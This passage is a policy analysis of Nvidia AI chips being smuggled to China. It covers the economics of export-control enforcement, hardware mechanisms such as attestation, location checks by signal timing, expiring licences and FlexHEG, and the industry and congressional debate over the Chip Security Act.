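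Huang's statements have followed the legal standard closely. In 2025, Nvidia mocked reports of smuggling, and Huang later said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted its chips. Gulf News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reports that when he conceded in December 2026 that smuggling was happening, he blamed "sources of leakages" in a complicated supply chain. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, told the *Financial Times* that Huang had dropped his claim that chip smuggling was "fake news", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

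But Huang still denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. This is compatible with his admission, because smugglers could have taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China without Nvidia believing that any particular customer was responsible. His denial doesn't address whether Nvidia looked as carefully as it should have. The Justice Department official who said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia spoke while the Megaspeed investigation was still open.

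The Taiwanese charges could weaken Nvidia's claim that it didn't know. Under American law, an employee's knowledge can count as the company's if the employee was acting for the company. That claim would be much harder to maintain if the accused Nvidia employee was trying to win sales for the company, but the case would show little about Nvidia if the employee was working alone for private gain.

In March 2026 Senators Warren and Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether Huang's earlier denials had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). A false statement to the government can itself break the export rules, but officials would again need to show what Huang knew when he made it.

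### Does breaking the rules pay?

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is larger. BIS confirmed the limit of twice the transaction value in the Applied Materials case. A criminal conviction can bring fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison.

Take a chip that sells for 100 and costs 25 to make. A company that knowingly sells it to a barred buyer makes 75. If BIS catches the company and imposes the maximum fine, the company pays 200. When the chance of a fine is p, the expected gain is

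75 − 200p.

This is positive when p is below 37.5%, so a company with no other use for the chip can expect to profit from breaking the rule unless it thinks a penalty is more likely than that.

During a shortage, the company could sell the same chip to a legal buyer. If that buyer would pay 90, the company gains only 10 by breaking the rule, and its expected gain is 10 − 200p, where p is the chance of a fine. The expected gain falls to zero when that chance reaches 5%.

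| Situation, for a sale at 100 | Gain from breaking the rule | Chance of a fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 75% margin, no legal buyer | 75 | 37.5% |
| 75% margin, a legal buyer pays 90 | 10 | 5% |
| 75% margin, no legal buyer, fine paid four years later | 75 | About 55% |
| 75% margin, no legal buyer, fine only 27% of the sale, as Seagate's was | 75 | None: the sale pays even if BIS always catches it |
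| Server maker with an 11% margin, no legal buyer | 11 | 5.5% |

The third row assumes that the company can earn 10% a year on its money, so a fine of 200 in four years' time costs it about 137 today. Applied Materials was fined nearly four years after its last shipment. In the fourth row, no amount of extra detection would help unless BIS also raised its fines.

Epoch AI's middle assumption is that investigators and reporters discover about 25% of smuggling. If a chip designer had the same chance of being fined, the maximum fine would deter it during a shortage but not when it had chips left over. However, in most of the cases in the table, someone discovered the diversion but the chip designer faced no charge, so its risk of a fine has probably been far below 25%.

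This doesn't mean that Nvidia has been deliberately selling to smugglers. While chips are scarce, it has little to gain from doing so, because it can sell nearly everything it makes at full price. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but most of that premium goes to the smugglers. The danger is greater in a slump, when Nvidia would want every order it could get. For chips designed for one market, such as the H20, the first row of the table also fits better than the second.

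The sum leaves out several deterrents. Prison is the most important for individuals, since an executive can't pass a sentence on to shareholders. The employees responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work at the company. BIS can also take away a company's right to export or to buy American goods, which for most firms is a worse threat than any fine. It did this in 2018 to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that depended on American chips, and ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks.

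The threat is less believable against Nvidia or TSMC. Stopping Nvidia from exporting would harm US allies and erase a large part of the stock market's value. Officials could still restrict sales to particular countries or demand closer supervision. A loss of trust can also hurt a supplier. Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed helped persuade Congress to pursue tighter rules.

Fines also work poorly on professional smugglers because a shell company can send its money abroad and close, leaving BIS with nobody to collect from. A trader who buys a server for 100 and sells it in China for 150 makes 50. If the fine is twice the sale price, or 300, a 17% chance of being caught should in theory deter him, but only if BIS can collect. CNAS calculates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which exceeds the annual budget of BIS at the time. Those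 figures are legal maximums, and the government would collect much of that money only if a supplier with substantial assets were also liable.

The law gives that supplier an incentive not to investigate its customers too closely. Suppose it suspects that one in five of a distributor's orders will end up in China, but has no proof about any of them. If it investigates thoroughly, it may have to give up those orders, whereas if it makes only the usual checks, it keeps the sales and can probably say that it didn't know. Raising the maximum fine does little to change this while the chance of liability is close to zero.

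### Who is watching?

CNAS notes that the White House asked Congress in 2025 to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Congress approved about $235 million for 2026. Nvidia takes in that much every four or five hours, and the budget has to cover both licensing and enforcement for everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. That is about two and a half times what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

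BIS has particularly few staff abroad. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed in other countries, while the United States exported roughly $2 trillion of goods. As of 2023, a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes most of the transit points in the smuggling cases. BIS carried out around 1,500 checks on buyers worldwide that year, for all kinds of goods. Total export value is a poor measure of the agency's workload. Most exports don't need a licence, but a server passing through three countries may need several checks, and many of the chips leave from Taiwan and never appear in American export figures.

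More officers would help because they could visit more data centres, return without warning and compare what they find with the sellers' records. Some smuggling would still get past them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. The Supermicro case allegedly involved the same trick on a much larger scale. An inspector can't tell from labels whether the chips behind them are real or will still be there next week.

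## How would controls built into chips work?

Controls built into chips, which researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms, would either report where a chip is and what it is doing or stop it from working outside set limits. Location checks are close to routine use because the newest AI chips already have most of what these checks require. Mechanisms that meter or restrict a chip's work mostly exist only as designs.

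A reporting mechanism only gives officials a lead, which is hard to act on if the chip is in Shanghai. A restricting mechanism works wherever the chip is, but mistakes and misuse do more harm, since a feature that stops smuggled chips could also shut down a lawful data centre. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", features that would disable a chip on command or outside a permitted area.

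| Mechanism | Reports or restricts? | What it could show or enforce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity | Reports | A particular chip is answering and runs approved firmware | Where the chip is and who uses it |
| Location verification | Reports | The chip is within a certain distance of a known place | Who is renting the chip |
| Attestation of workload | Reports | How much computation the chip has done | What the computation was for |
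| Expiring licence | Restricts | The chip stops unless someone renews its permission | Misuse before the licence runs out |
| Limits on links | Restricts | Only a certain number of chips can train a model together | Harmful uses that need few chips |
| FlexHEG | Both | The chip keeps to rules that several parties have agreed | Anything the hardware can't measure |

### Proving which chip is answering

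In the Supermicro case, the conspirators allegedly put real serial numbers on dummy servers to fool inspectors. A dummy could not pass a cryptographic check. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and a description of the firmware it is running, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is different each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer.

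The signed reply is called an attestation. Companies already use attestations for their own security. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which set out much of this agenda, points out that Google uses features on its chips to verify remotely that nobody has compromised them.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites the security expert James Petrie, who found in Nvidia's own documents that its processors already contain the necessary key. But Nvidia says it supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That excludes the older H100s and H200s that appear in several smuggling cases.

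### Working out where the chip is

Most proposals for locating a chip measure how long it takes to answer, rather than using GPS. Trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that owners could fake them.

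Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

If a chip replies to the verifier in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It could be only 300 km away, because indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to sign its reply all add delay. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply to get the tightest limit.

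Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Malaysia, and it answers a landmark server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The signal takes at most 5 milliseconds each way, so at the speed of ordinary fibre the chip must be inside a circle reaching about 1,000 km from Singapore. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, but it could still be in Singapore or parts of Indonesia. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two circles overlap. A cautious verifier might use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because some connections are faster than ordinary fibre. The limit from Singapore then becomes 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

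A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the chip took 30 milliseconds to answer the Singapore server, it could be in China or in a badly connected building nearby. Honest owners therefore need landmark servers close to their data centres.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts this method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a short delay inside the chip can cause an error that large. Two supporters of the Chip Security Act give larger figures. The CAIS Action Fund says about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60. Any of these would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from China. But some data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor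 are only about 20 miles from Singapore, so even the best figure would not always show whether a chip was in Malaysia or Singapore.

The published tests are small but encouraging. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) timed signals to a rented AI chip and compared the results with its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one reported an impossibly fast reply because its recorded location was wrong. The method discarded that point because it disagreed with the others. A real system would also need to be sure where its measuring points were.

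Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year. Transformer cites an estimate that the system could be ready in as little as six months. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses response times to help check locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

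CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and compares this approach with the alternatives. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying smuggling and enforcement conditions. One of the researchers told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. These findings come from a model, and nobody has yet run either system on the scale it describes. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results.

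### What a location doesn't reveal

A location check can't show who is renting a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The signals would look the same in both cases. Location checks can therefore help enforce controls on shipments but do little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access.

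The method also works only when the chip is installed and connected to a network. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, it can't detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This would matter for the 50,000 or so chips that inspectors didn't find at Megaspeed's sites. If the chips supported the check and were running in data centres outside China, Megaspeed could prove it quickly. If they were still in boxes, the check wouldn't work and inspectors would have to look for them in person.

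Officials also need to know where each chip is supposed to be. If a chip replies from Jakarta, that could be a violation or the result of a lawful resale. CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. Without such a register, smugglers could leave their chips disconnected from the system, and officials might never notice they were missing.

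### Measuring what a chip computes

Workload attestation would apply the same kind of signature to a record of what the chip has done, which at its simplest is a count of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that the H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use, power consumption and traffic with other chips. Engineers could adapt these counters for governance by having the chip sign the totals and send them to a verifier.

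Such a count could show whether a developer had crossed a legal threshold like the European Union's 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, a cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the threshold in about 29 days:

10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 2.5 million seconds = 10^25 operations.

If the signed totals were well below this, and the verifier knew they covered every chip the developer could use, the developer could not have trained such a model in that period. If the totals were above it, the developer might have trained one large model, trained many small ones, or answered customers' questions. Heavy traffic between thousands of chips would suggest a single large training run. But the part of training in which a model learns from its own answers looks much like serving customers.

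More detailed checks would cover the job a chip runs, such as how much computation a training run used or which dataset. The chip would run the job in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the system that outsiders can verify but not read. It could then sign a statement about the job without revealing the data or the model. The H100 has such an environment, but Nvidia did not build it to convince a suspicious government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a rating of low technological readiness for on-chip mechanisms, partly because nobody had built a working prototype.

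Even a perfect record of the computation wouldn't reveal its purpose. The same model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison, and the arithmetic may be almost identical.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence goes beyond reporting by controlling whether a chip can run. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a signed file that allows a particular chip to work for a certain time or number of operations. The chip checks the signature, records how much of the licence it has used, and stops or slows down when the licence runs out, until the owner loads a new file. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can load the file by hand, without a permanent connection to the licensing body.

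*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding licensing to chips through a firmware update. The chip would need three fairly common security features: it must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block a return to older versions, and keep a protected record of its usage even when turned off. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. By the paper's estimate, existing chips with these features could support licensing within a year, but without new hardware the system would be vulnerable to physical attack.

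A licence could make smuggling much less profitable. Suppose a smuggled chip sells for 150 because the buyer expects to use it for five years. If the chip stopped working after 30 days because the buyer couldn't renew its licence, it would be worth about 2.5 at the same monthly rate. To refuse renewal, the licensing body would have to find out that the chip had been smuggled, so it could require a successful location check before each renewal.

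Shorter licences would let regulators react faster when a lawful owner starts doing something dangerous, but would make data centres less reliable. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s needed about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, so an owner with a new 30-day licence could finish the training run before the chips stopped. A one-day licence would prevent that, but an office closure or a computer fault at the licensing body could then stop every chip that depended on it.

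Anyone who stole the secret key for signing licences could license any chip, and a government that controlled the key could threaten to turn off another country's data centres. Customers abroad have good reason to worry about this even if they intend to follow every rule.

### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, but a developer can serve the finished model from many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other. Limiting the links between chips would therefore restrict training more than serving. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could verify how a cluster is connected and limit the number of chips in it. In one version, called a fixed set, each chip has a list of approved partners. It checks their identities using digital signatures, exchanges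 data with them at full speed, and allows only a slow connection to anything else.

The owner of a set of 256 H100s could run a very large model but would struggle to train one. Together the chips have about 20,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold many copies of a model with a trillion parameters. But at 40% of their capacity, they would need just over three years to perform 10^25 operations.

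This only works if the connection between sets of chips is very slow. For example, chips training a model with 70 billion parameters might calculate for ten seconds and then exchange 140 gigabytes of results.

| Connection speed | Time to exchange the results | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s (H100) | 0.16 seconds | 1.5% |
| 400 GB/s (H800) | 0.35 seconds | 3.4% |
| 1 GB/s (a strict limit) | 140 seconds | 93% |

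This simplified calculation helps explain why the 2022 limit on connection speed achieved so little. The H800's slower link adds only a few percent to a developer's training time, while a link of 1 gigabyte per second would make this kind of training impractical. The 1-gigabyte limit would barely affect chatbot users, since the text of an answer needs only a few hundred bytes per second.

Nvidia slowed the links between chips on the A800 and H800, so chip designers can sell hardware with a fixed speed limit. Giving each chip a secure list of partner chips is harder, because the chips must identify one another reliably and the owner must not be able to change the list. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes fixed sets of chips and slower links, but warns that some mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure. The limits would also be less effective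 if developers found ways to train models with much less communication between chips.

### FlexHEG: rules that several parties set

The mechanisms above each enforce one kind of rule, usually on behalf of one government. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would let several parties agree on rules and change them without replacing the chips. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two main requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to write new rules as software.

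*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic system. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor, which would monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Suppose three governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without their approval. They write the rule as a program, and each signs it. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs the rule. When a developer starts a large job, the guarantee processors in the cluster add up the operations and stop the job at the limit unless they receive a signed approval. Afterwards, they can prove that the developer followed the rule, without revealing the model.

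If all three governments must sign off on each job, any one of them can stop it. If two signatures are enough, any two governments can approve a job over the third's objection. Rivals might accept such a system more readily than a licence controlled by Washington. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) also proposes making the designs open source so that every party can look for hidden weaknesses. Each party would still have to check that factories had built the chips according to the design.

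*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options for placing the guarantee processor, including building it into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and an "interlock" design based on the part that connects a chip to the network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

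FlexHEG could cover much more than the other mechanisms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists operation counts, dataset size, model structure and licences for particular uses as things it could cover. But a rule has to refer to something the guarantee processor can measure. FlexHEG could enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, for example, but it could enforce a ban on models that help to make biological weapons only if someone first devised a test for such models and the chips could run it.

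No one has built a complete FlexHEG system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a narrow version for location checks would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. A system that interpreted and enforced general rules about training would probably take longer.

The sealed enclosure could also hurt honest owners if a faulty sensor destroyed a working chip. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year for ordinary faults. If false alarms destroyed another 0.01% a year, a data centre would hardly notice. At 1%, they would more than triple its chip losses, and owners would have good reason to reject the enclosure.

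### Security against the chip's owner

A hardware-enabled mechanism has to resist the chip's owner, who has the chip in hand and can spend years studying it, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. CNAS warned that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. This is the main reason a mechanism can work well in a demonstration and still be unsuitable for chips in a hostile country.

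An attacker who extracted the secret key could make another device pass as the chip, and reports signed with that key could no longer be trusted. Attackers could also target the landmark servers, because a verifier that trusted a compromised server would accept false measurements from it. CSET wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, which would also keep chip makers from checking their own sales.

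In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel tried to identify chips without a stored key, using small physical differences between chips as a fingerprint. In small-scale tests, they recognised chips they had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. That is promising, but an enforcement system would have to recognise chips reliably after years of use and among millions of similar ones.

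Licences need stronger protection than location reports because an attacker who defeats a licence gets a working chip without limits. In the 2024 firmware design, an attacker has relatively few parts to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check for permission and disable part of the chip if permission was missing. An attacker would have to defeat far more than one central check. This would require a new chip design, so it can't protect chips already in data centres.

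How much protection a chip needs depends on where it is going. CNAS suggests starting with firmware and then making chips tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves permanent marks. Tamper-evident chips may be enough in a friendly country where inspectors can visit. Chips in places that inspectors can't enter would need to be fully tamper-proof. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years.

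A mechanism can be useful even if some people can break it. If defeating a location check takes a hardware laboratory, a trader moving a few servers may give up, but a government that wants 100,000 chips may decide that the laboratory is worth the money. Location checks could therefore stop much ordinary smuggling and still be much too weak to support a treaty between rival states.

New security features could also soon cover most of the world's AI computing power, even if they could be added only to new chip designs, as long as every major manufacturer included them. If that computing power keeps doubling about every nine months, three-quarters of it will be in chips less than 18 months old.

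## Will chip makers build and run such controls?

Nvidia can already check where its newest chips are, and it now plans to require some foreign customers to take part in these checks. For about 18 months before that, it resisted proposals to make the checks compulsory, and it still rejects any feature that would let someone else disable a chip.

### From refusal to requirement

In the spring of 2025, Nvidia said it could not track its products after selling them, TechSpot reported. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a particle physicist and designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology needed for tracking was already in the chips. He planned a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up.

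Such talk soon reached Beijing, where the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents about a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system, that it said Nvidia had built into the H20 (CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*). In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, assured China that the chips contained no such features and told the US government that they never should contain them.

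Reber argued that because Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, a remote off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. But he did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

Four months later Nvidia announced a product on the permitted side of that line. Nvidia described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, mainly to find overheating chips, spikes in power use and faulty connections. It could also indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia made the product,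 Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but Nvidia later began requiring it for some cloud firms. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud firms in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds based outside the United States to use the tool, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), Bloomberg's reporters called the wider overhaul a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

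The announcement left out most of what a customer would need to know. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date, did not name the chips covered, and did not explain what would happen to an operator that refused. Nvidia also said that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but not how many it has in use altogether.

Imports by Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, allow a rough estimate of the monitored chips' share of Nvidia's sales. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware that cost about $34,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 would amount to about 3 million chips, and the monitored chips would be 3% of that total. Newer chips cost more and the sales include networking equipment, so the share could easily be twice as high. The monitored chips must be a much smaller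 share of all the Nvidia chips now running.

The requirement also applies only to neoclouds. The buyer in the Supermicro case claimed to want $2.5 billion of servers for its own use, and a company that made the same claim today might not have to install anything.

### Testing the objections

Nvidia resists such controls on the grounds that they could create security flaws, expose it to liability and reduce its sales. These objections are much stronger against features that disable chips than against features that report on them. Nvidia also lists compulsory tracking and throttling of its chips as risks in its reports to investors.

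Reber's main security precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government would have held spare keys to every device. Researchers found flaws in the design, and users distrusted it because of the spare keys. The signing key for expiring chip licences would be a similar weakness.

A location check needs no such key, because the verifier uses only public keys. Somebody who broke into the verifier's computers might learn where the world's AI chips are, which would be useful to a thief or a hostile army, but could not switch the chips off. Transformer makes a similar point in reply to Nvidia's statement. The reporting software does give attackers another program to exploit, but Nvidia evidently accepts that risk to monitor temperatures.

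An off switch creates a liability risk that location reporting doesn't, because it can shut a chip down. Reber wrote that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. If a compulsory off switch failed and shut down a hospital's scanners, the chip maker could expect lawsuits. Congress could protect companies that had followed the rule from those lawsuits, though that wouldn't help the patients.

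Tracking chips' locations can give a supplier knowledge it would rather not have, because its liability when a customer diverts chips usually depends on what it knew. If Nvidia's own records placed a customer's chips in Shanghai and it kept selling to that customer, it could hardly plead ignorance. Suppliers would find this objection awkward to raise in public, and for the government it is one of the best arguments for tracking.

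Lost sales are the hardest objection to dismiss because they depend on what customers believe about a chip. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political problems eased (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). At the time, Chinese officials were pressing local companies to stop buying the chips. They also raised security fears after American discussion of backdoors and kill switches, and very few licensed sales followed.

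That is evidence that proposals alone can put off buyers, but it is weaker evidence about location checks, since the alarm was largely about disabling chips, and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. In the countries where smugglers operate, legitimate buyers seem more willing to accept such controls. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new American rules were "another hurdle", but that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get chips, "we're going to do it".

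He was speaking during a chip shortage. If chips became plentiful, a foreign government that disliked American tracking might buy from Huawei instead. But Transformer considered this argument and judged Huawei to be far behind in both quality and scale.

The industry adds its own objection that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster co-sponsored the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement on 30 November makes his account easy to believe.

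*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also finds that software-only checks are feasible and fairly cheap. The SIA would have a better case if it limited its argument to stronger mechanisms, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version that month. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require companies to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),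 a Washington think tank. Foster's other idea, to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, did not become a requirement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares these deadlines with the original ones. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the committee's text at length.

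| Requirement | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule that makes companies report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| A government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| The stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

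If the bill became law in December 2026, exported chips might not need stronger mechanisms until about December 2030. A one-year deadline would allow roughly two and a half times as much unsecured compute to be exported as a 180-day deadline, if exports grow as fast as the whole market, which doubles about every nine months.

The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The department could require chips to answer timed signals, or it could accept "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's data centre. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* presents the bill as a measured approach, partly because of this flexibility. But the same flexibility means the act could come fully into force without any chip maker adding anything to its chips.

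Rehman's main criticism is that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. Owners who had notice could prepare, as the conspirators in the Supermicro case allegedly did. The requirement also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which a reluctant company could cite to justify doing less. The department is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and location checks are much less useful without one.

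Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, because the SIA and another trade group, TechNet, had written to the committee in July 2025 to complain of "burdensome" tracking and ask for a full feasibility review first. But engineers might also have asked for more than 180 days on technical grounds. AMD has left most of the public argument to trade groups, though it joined Nvidia in asking the White House to intervene against the chip bills of 2026. Google belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which opposed those bills in September.

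Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting the act, according to an NBC News report summarised in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that the act would make American chip companies more competitive, though it would probably also bring the signatories more work.

On 5 December 2026 the act was still waiting for the final defence bill, and its wording there may differ from the March version. In its announcement five days earlier, Nvidia explicitly backed legislation to support the remote access rules. On smuggling, it said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

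### Control for business reasons

Nvidia already exerts considerable control over customers when it has its own reasons to. The Information reported in November 2026 that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips to them. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the terms (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Its financial commitments to neoclouds also depend on the operator raising the money, installing the equipment and winning Nvidia's approval.

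In a shortage, it makes commercial sense for Nvidia to require buyers to name their end customers and show that their data centers are ready. If one AI company asks three neoclouds for the same capacity, all three may order chips for it, and Nvidia would then receive orders for three times the real demand. Customer names would reveal the duplicate orders. Chips delivered before a building is finished sit idle when another customer could be using them.

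The same list would help to enforce the remote access rule, because it names the people who will use the chips. Huang was right to tell senators that identifying these users is hard, since a neocloud could list a front company or change customers after delivery. But if The Information is right, Nvidia had already begun asking neoclouds who their customers are.

Nvidia has also acted quickly through its partners. After BIS issued the remote access rule, Nvidia told the manufacturers that build its servers to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to the *Financial Times*. Before the rule, it had already said it would not sell to firms that rented more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies. Some distributors went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Since Nvidia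 could halt shipments to four countries, it could probably also have told its partners to stop supplying Megaspeed when it stopped doing so itself.

Analysts at Jefferies estimate that the remote access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, or 10–14% of its latest annual rate. So Nvidia does accept expensive rules when the government imposes them and the company's conduct is under investigation, but it has been much less willing to take on such costs voluntarily.

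In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that detected attempts to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Miners had been buying up the cards, and Nvidia wanted gamers to get them. Recognising a particular computation and slowing it down is considerably more ambitious than reporting a chip's location. Nvidia soon released a driver that removed the limit by mistake, and miners later found other ways around it. The episode shows that Nvidia was willing to restrict its chips when it saw a commercial reason, and that such restrictions are hard to keep secure.

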